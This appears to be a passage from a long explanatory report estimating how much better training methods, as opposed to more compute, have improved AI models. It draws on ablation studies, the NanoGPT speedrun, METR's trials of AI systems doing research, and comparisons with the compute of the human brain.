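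The contribution of better data alone is hard to measure. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched the smallest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth as many training tokens. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, points out that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, so part of the tenfold saving came from using data more sensibly. He estimates the gain from better text at 2 to 4 times. In a public contest that fixes both the data and the approximate size of the model, training efficiency has improved by only about 1.6 times a year.

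Developers can also prepare models for the tests that researchers use to compare them, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Ho and colleagues checked for this in 2025 by comparing models' scores on tests that AI companies advertise and on tests they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, equal to two to three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference could have been due to chance. This suggests that deliberate preparation accounts for a small part of the gain, but it doesn't rule out that all the tests favour skills that are easy to train and measure.

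Longer reasoning also complicates the estimates. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. But Scher notes that the newer model costs more to run because it writes much longer answers, which offsets part of the saving in training each time someone uses it.

### Comparison with a limit of ten to a hundred times

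A 22,000-fold gain is more than four orders of magnitude, which is incompatible with a limit of one to two orders of magnitude on the total contribution of better software to language models since 2014. Even the slow end of the 2024 study's confidence interval, a gain of about 190-fold, is slightly above that limit. The 44-fold gain in image recognition and Whitfill's most severe correction both fit within it.

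Both figures could be right if the limit applies only to future gains. Developers would then have already found most of the available improvements, and at Epoch AI's rate of 10 times a year they would use up the remaining two orders of magnitude in about two years. The past record shows no sign of a slowdown. Ho and colleagues split their data at each year from 2016 to 2020 and found faster progress after the split every time. The difference was large for the 2017 split and usually small for the others, and they had too little data to detect a modest change in either direction.

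Both could also be true if the limit applies to developers with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and they attribute most of the rest to methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. On this view, a laboratory that had kept its 2012 computers would have gained roughly 10 to 100 times from software, while the largest companies gained roughly 10,000 times.

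This is one reason why a gain made while compute grew is not yet evidence that developers could have made the same gain without that growth. The 22,000-fold figure is how much more compute old methods would need to match the large models of 2023. People with only the chips of 2014 could not have trained those models by any known method.

A second difficulty is that the formula treats everything that improved from year to year, other than model size and training data, as an effect of time. Over the same period, companies hired more researchers, bought more chips for experiments and trained larger models that could produce data for smaller ones. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The data include no period when hardware stayed fixed, so no statistical method can show from them how fast software would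 have improved on fixed hardware.

Individual models offer some evidence that a better model doesn't always need a larger training run. Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress* includes an analysis of why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 units higher on the 2025 capability scale, about as much as the best models normally gain in a year. OpenAI did this by doing more post-training on a smaller model. The comparison counts only the compute used to train the two models, not the experiments through which OpenAI learned how to do it.

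## Controlled experiments on training methods

In a controlled experiment, the researcher chooses both the training method and the amount of compute, so their effects aren't mixed together as they are in data on published models. In a common design called an ablation, the researcher removes one method from a modern training recipe, retrains the model, and measures how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Such experiments are the main evidence for the claim that software gains at small scale have been less than a hundredfold.

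### Removing one method at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions could achieve. This is an easy target, since a modern transformer reaches it with about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which an H100 chip could in principle perform in one second.

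The methods they tested included normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range, and position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens. They also tested optimisers, the procedures that adjust the parameters during training.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each step of the network | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
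| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Recent schedules for the size of each adjustment | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change gained a factor of two. Papers that introduce a method usually report larger gains than later comparisons find, and tuning is one likely reason. In these experiments, gradient descent did very badly when the model processed more than 128 text samples before each adjustment. The gap narrowed to 1.67 only with settings that other researchers had recently recommended.

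The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together to build a "retro" transformer, close to the original 2017 design. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with the type of network that transformers replaced, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

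They explain the shortfall by analogy with cars. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, removing one modern method from a modern recipe can do more damage than lacking that method did in older recipes. The totals depend on how one reads the data. Individual training curves give 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9, but all of these are far below a hundred.

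### Adding methods to a plain model

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, worked in the opposite direction and added methods to a plain version of GPT-2. They trained models of two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. For each method, they counted how many steps the model needed to match the plain version's final loss. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

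| Method added | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues divide methods into "compute-independent" ones, which help at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly when the developer uses a lot of compute. They class the first three methods in the table as compute-independent and the two attention methods, multi-query and sparse attention, as compute-dependent. As the theory predicts, both attention methods harmed the smaller model and were nearly neutral in the larger one. However, neither helped at any scale tested.

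The results for the compute-independent group fit the theory less well. The combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with a constant benefit. The short training runs may be partly responsible. A full run of the larger model takes about 600,000 steps, so a method that only speeds up early training would look better in these short runs than in a full one.

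Multiplying the separate gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. The gains overlapped far less than in the ablations. This fits the car analogy, since adding better parts to an old car one at a time should not cause the same mismatch.

FlashAttention saved almost no steps, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

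### Why larger training runs gained more

Before the transformer, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one token at a time and updates a running summary of the text so far, so it has to finish each token before it starts the next. A transformer uses attention, which compares each token directly with the earlier ones, and it can process all the tokens of a text in parallel during training.

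Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L = 1.9 + A/C<sup>α</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute removes 19% of the loss above 1.9 for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. With these exponents, the ratio of the compute it needs to the compute the transformer needs for the same loss grows about 1.9-fold each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

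The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating these results to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

Results from 2017 support a gap of roughly that size. Using figures from the paper that introduced the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the transformer matched the best earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown's comparison of translation networks gave a factor of 61.

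The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. The improvements to the transformer since 2017 therefore seem to help by a similar factor at every scale tested.

Another scale-dependent improvement came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that developers should increase model size and data in about equal proportion. With a hundred times more compute, the 2020 rule gives a model 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much data, while the 2022 rule increases both about tenfold. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, this change reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>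 and about 18 at 10<sup>24</sup>.

### From under 100 to 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. They multiply it by estimates from other research for methods they could not easily test: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The product is about 76, so they put the total gain at that scale below 100-fold.

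For 2023 they use a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At that scale, they estimate that replacing the LSTM with an early transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, rebalancing by 3.7 and the remaining improvements by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the new architecture and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total.

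The 3,360 figure excludes better data and tokenisation. Multiplying it by the same factors of 3 and 1.6 gives about 16,000, which is close to the 22,000 from the statistical study. This agreement may be luck, because either figure could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

The main weakness is how far the 2023 estimate extrapolates from the experiments. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters and, by the 6ND rule, took about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train. The estimate extends the curves to runs that use more than 60,000 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at a compute level where they had measurements, they got totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure.

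The LSTM may also have been less well tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better training recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Earlier evidence is mixed on whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. A study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but a study of translation found little difference among several designs, including a hybrid of the two.

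The experiments largely omit improvements in data and post-training. The factor of 3 for datasets comes from other researchers' comparisons, and one of those researchers' own datasets reportedly gave a factor of 10. The analysis also stops in 2023, before developers started training models to reason at length. It is therefore much better evidence about network design than about all the changes that have made AI systems more capable.

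Even so, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a response from August 2026, argues that the paper may understate how much progress depends on scale. It points out that Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2, while *Towards Greater Leverage* and another study found that it grows with compute. Those two studies disagree widely about its size. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a gain of 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the other study estimates a gain of 20 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

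Forethought, a research organisation, also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, works better at large scale. A model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward its successes, and very small models may almost never succeed. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Other improvements may shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data improved results when compute was scarce but worsened them when compute was plentiful.

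### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a different kind of evidence because its entrants keep looking for new improvements. They try to find the fastest way to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. The contest began in May 2024 with a reimplementation of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) that took 45 minutes to train.

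METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counts 82 records up to April 2026, with a total speedup of 33 times. The record was then a little over 80 seconds. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the gain came from needing fewer operations, and that better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The starting code already used the hardware well.

A 33-fold gain in less than two years is about sixfold a year, but much of this came from catching up with existing research. The original GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the first entrants could adopt five years of published work. METR (2026) analyzed the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup, and sorted the improvements by origin. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas that entrants had substantially adapted a factor of 3.0, and ideas they had invented a factor of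 1.6.

Muon, one of the contest's inventions, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2. It is an optimiser that evens out each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it.

Gundlach accounts for the catching up by spreading the gain over the years since GPT-2, which gives a rate of 1.6 times a year. Progress was somewhat faster in the more recent part of the contest. In the roughly 15 months from January 2025 to April 2026, entrants cut the training time by 57%, a 2.3-fold speedup.

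The speedrun record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The earlier plateau therefore did not mean that progress had reached a limit.

METR also estimated the work and money behind each improvement. Two leading entrants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind every record were broadly similar. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each further 1% reduction, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Halving the training time again would take about 69 such steps and cost around $170,000 if the cost per step stayed the same.

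Surprisingly, the hours of work needed for each percent of improvement stayed about the same as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. They should have risen if entrants were running out of easy ideas. METR doubts that this rate would hold over a wider range. Its estimates depend heavily on people's memories and leave out the work behind published research that entrants borrowed. Still, they show no sign that the contest was close to a limit.

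Hardware was not the main obstacle either. The two entrants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". A full trial in this contest takes a couple of minutes, so it shows little about research on methods that work only in large models.

### What AI models added

METR then gave six AI models the same task. The models worked alone, starting from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run could use 32 H100s and up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, comparable to the gain from one or two human records.

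The same gains would have taken about $2,500 to $3,750 of human labour. METR's comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because its setup encouraged wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. But cheaper experiments would not have made the gains larger. Most of the models' ideas were small adjustments to settings, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only the ideas that produced about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

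Newer systems have done better. In June 2026, the company Recursive used its AI system to cut the record by nearly 3%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a larger trial on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The company tested 18 models without internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human recipe needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, which closed 82% of the gap. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. They mostly found the same kinds of idea, and the best models tested and combined them more carefully.

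### Fixed scale and a limit of ten to a hundred times

Several of these results fall within the 10- to 100-fold range associated with Kurzweil. Others, which count more kinds of improvement or apply to larger training runs, fall well outside it.

| What the comparison covers | Scale | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Network design and optimisers, from the LSTM to the modern transformer | about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 7.9 |
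| The same, with estimates for data, tokenisation and mixture of experts | about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 76 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, with fixed data | 124 million parameters | 33 |
| Speedrun gains plus better data and better use of data since 2019 | 124 million parameters | about 300 |
| Training time since the original GPT-2, including faster arithmetic | GPT-2 | 707 |
| From the LSTM to the methods of 2023, without better data | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 3,360 (extrapolated) |

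Gundlach got the rough estimate of 300 by multiplying the speedrun's gain by Karpathy's tenfold saving in training tokens. The figure of 707 comes from an analysis by Parker Whitfill that METR cites. That figure measures the speedup on fixed hardware, so it includes gains from techniques such as FlashAttention and lower-precision numbers.

For small models, better network designs and optimisers have made training roughly ten to a hundred times more efficient in about a decade. Gundlach thinks training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off, particularly if researchers make larger changes to the architecture.

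A small fixed scale is also the wrong comparison for a world where hardware stops improving now. The largest developers could keep training very large models on the chips they have. If a new method's advantage grows with compute, they would get the full benefit at their current scale without buying more chips.

Suppose a new architecture matched the transformer's efficiency at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP but improved on its exponent as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's. A developer training with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would become about 170 times more efficient by switching to it. A university group limited to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP would see no improvement, so its experiments would give little reason to pursue the idea.

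Forethought argues that scale dependence could therefore lower or raise a forecast for fixed hardware. It could lower the forecast because past progress at any fixed scale was slower than the headline figures imply, or raise it because today's large stock of chips may bring methods within reach that nobody could have recognised with the computers of 2012. The experiments cannot show how often such methods appear, because they cover a period with only one change of architecture on the scale of the move from LSTMs to transformers.

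## How far software could go before reaching a limit

No theorem sets a minimum for the computation that intelligence needs, so people who estimate how much software could still improve usually compare AI with the human brain, which acquires a broad set of abilities within one lifetime on about ten watts. One such estimate is that better software could eventually be equivalent to having ten trillion times (13 orders of magnitude) more compute.

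### The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP while that person learns. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, this would take about 30 years. They compare this with the training of a future model they call GPT-6, writing in February 2025, before OpenAI released the models that now carry the name. If training computation grew by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, training GPT-6 would take about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

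They then assume that the finished model does as much useful work per operation as a brain. On that assumption, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much compute to train as a brain uses to learn. A training method as efficient as human learning would therefore cut training compute by five orders of magnitude.

The second step is to estimate how far a training method could improve on the brain. Davidson and colleagues think people learn from poor data, since they spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study. They also consider the brain "severely undertrained", with very little experience for its size, as large language models were before Chinchilla. The brain's algorithms probably aren't the best possible either, since evolution searches blindly and has to build with living cells, and some people learn much better than others with similar brains. Davidson and colleagues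 add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for these reasons, which brings the total to 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

They estimate that chips could improve by only about six orders of magnitude before reaching a physical limit on energy use. By that estimate, software has more room to improve than chips do, whereas Kurzweil put more emphasis on chips. They call their work a rough research note and express limited confidence in its methods.

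### Redoing the first step for late 2026

A training run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is probably too large for December 2026. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the largest runs have since grown at the fivefold annual rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest would take about 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by December 2026. This figure is an extrapolation. The best model also need not come from the largest run, since OpenAI chose to use less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

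With this figure, the first step gives about four orders of magnitude instead of five. The total becomes 8 to 16, with a midpoint of 12.

The assumption that a model and a brain are equally useful per operation matters just as much. Current models hold more knowledge than any one person and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, but they still do some jobs worse than a competent employee. The more useful a model is relative to a brain, the more efficient its training was and the smaller the gap to the brain.

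### How much computation the brain performs

The figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP depends on an estimate of the brain's computing speed. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) considers four ways to estimate that speed and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which funds AI research.

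He gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the brain's signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

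A second method scales up from regions whose function computers can already reproduce, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith trusts it less, because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and researchers don't fully know what the visual cortex does. He only briefly discusses a third method, which is based on how much information the brain's parts can exchange.

The remaining method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule. A brain running on ten watts could therefore erase at most 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can perform at most that many FLOP a second. The true figure is probably much lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020),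 Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, expects this method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. He puts the chance that matching it requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second at under 10%. How much software could still improve depends heavily on where the requirement falls in this range.

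| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP over 30 years of learning | Gap to a run of 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, in orders of magnitude | Total after adding 4 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 6 | 10 to 18 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 | 8 to 16 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 | 6 to 14 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | −2 | 2 to 10 |

In the last row, present training methods would already be about a hundred times as efficient as human learning. However, Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough, and he points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's, so the minimum could be lower than any of his figures.

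### Evolution's contribution and the value of a FLOP

Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. If that counts as training, a person's abilities took far more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to produce, and AI training may not be inefficient at all.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, considers this objection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) and mostly rejects it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He thinks evolution settled things like the network's layout, and that a small team of programmers could find equally good settings by trial and error. Kurzweil's estimate that the useful part of the genome compresses to 30 to 100 million bytes supports this view, since that leaves little room for detailed knowledge. By comparison, a model with ten billion parameters takes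 up five billion bytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

A short recipe can still require a very large search to find. But once researchers have it, they can use it in every later training run without repeating the search. The evolution objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that large gains will come quickly than to doubt that they are possible.

It is also unclear whether a FLOP on a chip is worth as much as one in the brain. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that the brain's operations are sparse, because few synapses carry a signal at any moment, while chips reach their advertised speeds only on dense matrix multiplication. Suppose 10<sup>14</sup> synapses each carry a signal once every ten seconds, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> signals a second. A program that recalculated every synapse 100 times a second, active or not, would perform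 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Over 30 years it would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, leaving a gap of three orders of magnitude to today's largest runs. Mixture-of-experts models already skip inactive parts of the network, but in large blocks.

Byrnes also compares the computation needed for training and for use. Raising a person to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of adult work. For AI, he cites an estimate that the same ratio could be several hundred million, about seven orders of magnitude higher. One explanation is that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes suspects this explains only part of the difference. The difference does not directly measure possible savings, because the ratio also rises whenever someone finds a way to run a trained model with less computation.

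### Human-level AI on a home computer

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics chip, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes the software available about three years after researchers learn how to build such a system.

He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but prefers the low end, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> a second at 1 FLOP each. The RTX 4090 roughly matches his upper figure, at about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. He thinks even this is generous, because a program could carry out the brain's learning method directly instead of imitating neurons. In his example, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which takes orders of magnitude longer.

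Imitating an old game console exactly takes far more computing power than imitating it closely enough to play its games. The Super Nintendo of 1990 generally ran at 3 million cycles a second, yet a programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly in software struggled to reach full speed on a computer running at 3 billion. Less exact programs had played the same games well enough on computers running at 25 million. For the brain, Byrnes suggests a reduction in computation of perhaps a hundredfold, but says he gives no justification for the number.

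Other forecasts were much higher. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was that AI that matches people would need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes thinks this is at least three and a half orders of magnitude too high. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more hardware.

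Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI best known for his warnings about it, goes much further. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much people could get from existing hardware through better algorithms alone, and mentioned OpenAI's 44-fold gain in image recognition. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He added that he would not be surprised if people eventually reached "AGI on a home computer from 1995", after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years. Kurzweil's formula gives about 1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second for a $1,000 computer of that year, nearly seven orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's central figure.

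Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims. A critic he cites objects that even simple processing of live video takes a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than a 286 can do. Byrnes adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, probably too little to hold the knowledge a person uses. The claim about 1995 computers avoids the worst of these problems but has no more evidence for it.

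Yudkowsky himself distrusts forecasts based on comparisons with biology. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* opens with an imaginary argument about Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010.

### Cannell's case that the brain is already efficient

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that evolution has left little room to improve the brain. A signal must carry enough energy to stand out from random noise, so the brain's wiring and synapses need a minimum amount of energy to work. Cannell adds up this energy and finds that a brain of this size uses no more than about ten times that minimum.

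*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this conclusion. Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt it: a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to move a bit from one place to another, without computing anything.

The dispute over energy efficiency has little bearing on software, because energy efficiency determines how many operations a joule can power, while a software gain reduces the number of operations a task needs. Cannell writes that his article does not directly address software efficiency, by which he means how well the methods a mind has learned suit its tasks.

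His evidence about learning is more relevant. People recognise complicated scenes within 0.1 to 1 second, and each processing step in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition needs only a dozen to a hundred steps. In board games, the AI system AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years. It learned from games as efficiently as people do but used computation less efficiently, because it examined far more positions for each move than a person can.

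The gap is larger in language. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, while an older person has encountered about 10 billion. He estimates that models of this type would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people to reach human performance. He thinks part of the difference comes from the data, since people also see the world that words describe, and children aren't taught with random paragraphs from the internet. But better data counts as a software gain, so software could still improve even if he is right.

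Cannell's own conclusion implies that software could still improve a great deal. He writes that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about a thousand graphics chips in a month or less. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a month of training would take about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the largest training run of late 2026. He and Davidson therefore nearly agree about how much software would have to improve to match the brain, but disagree about how much further it could improve after that.

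In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that mature designs reach a point where improving one quality means sacrificing another, but he accepts that a young field starts far from that point. Training software still seems young in this sense, since entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun halved their training time without any clear rise in the work needed for each improvement.

### How much a network can store

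A parameter stored in 4 bits can hold at most 4 bits of information, however good the training. If recording a fact takes 100 bits, a model with a billion such parameters can store at most 40 million facts. This limits how far developers can shrink a model that has to rely on facts stored in its parameters, although a smaller model could retrieve facts from a database.

Estimates of how much the brain stores differ by several orders of magnitude. Cannell multiplies 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by 5 bits each and gets 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 125,000 gigabytes. Byrnes first put a person's useful knowledge at no more than about 10 gigabytes, the result of permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word.

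The change weakens Byrnes's case for the gaming computer. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes from memory per second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second but 100 gigabytes only ten times. The larger amount also would not fit in the chip's memory. Byrnes kept his forecast anyway because he thinks a mind uses only a small part of what it knows at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a reminder before they see a connection.

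Byrnes also came to think that learning requires much more capacity than storing what has been learned. A learner must track many possible explanations until the evidence rules most of them out. That would explain why developers get better results by training a large network and then distilling it than by training a small one from the start.

Byrnes estimates that the text of Peek's books would compress to about 3 gigabytes, which would fill six billion 4-bit parameters. At two bytes a word, that is about 1.5 billion words, or two billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass through the text would take about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Even if the network needed a thousand passes to learn the books, training would take about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than today's largest runs. On this rough estimate, storage limits rule out very small models but still allow training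 with far less compute.

### Going beyond the brain

The same arithmetic raises doubts about the second step of the 13-orders estimate. If methods eight orders of magnitude better than the brain's were possible, the middle of the 4 to 12 range, training could produce human-level ability with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a brain does that much computation in ten seconds. It is enough to train a network of six billion parameters on about 280,000 tokens, or two or three books. A network trained by anything like present methods could not learn what a person knows from so little text.

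The estimate is harder to refute when read as an increase in effective compute, which is how Davidson and colleagues express it. It can then mean that the best possible methods would make today's largest training run as good as one that used about 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP with present methods. That may be true, but nobody could ever check it, and present methods might not reach the same ability with any amount of compute.

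The numbers behind the second step are guesses. Davidson says he asked people with relevant expertise how large each possible improvement over the brain might be, then had others review the results. In a later forecast, for example, he allowed a factor of 3 to 300 for better data and 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. He multiplied all the low guesses together to get the bottom of the overall range, and all the high guesses to get the top. A critic asked why the learning algorithm factor could not be 300 or three million. Davidson agreed that this part was especially poorly grounded and that his range should have been wider.

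In that forecast, he also lowered the upper end from 12 orders of magnitude to 10, partly because some of the gains might overlap. With the late-2026 training figure, the total is 8 to 14 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11.

Byrnes doubts that large gains beyond the brain exist. He estimates that leaving out irrelevant functions, such as smell, would save about a factor of two. He is less sure whether silicon suits the brain's method better or worse than neurons do. Silicon could well suit it better, since he thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for slow nerve signals.

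Chess gives some support to the other side. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes quotes, observed in 2018 that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. He thought it conceivable that a brain designed for science, but no more sophisticated than a crow's, could outperform human scientists. As he acknowledged, science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but nobody knows by how much.

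### Comparison with ten to a hundred times

The table shows how much training compute each view implies is needed for human-level ability. To put the figures on one scale, it treats the best models of late 2026 as roughly equal to a person, which is too simple.

| View | Training compute with the best methods | Orders of magnitude below 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Software can improve only 10 to 100 times | 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> | 1 to 2 |
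| Cannell: a thousand chips for a month | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.5 |
| Davidson and colleagues, matching the brain | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 |
| Byrnes: 20 years at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5 |
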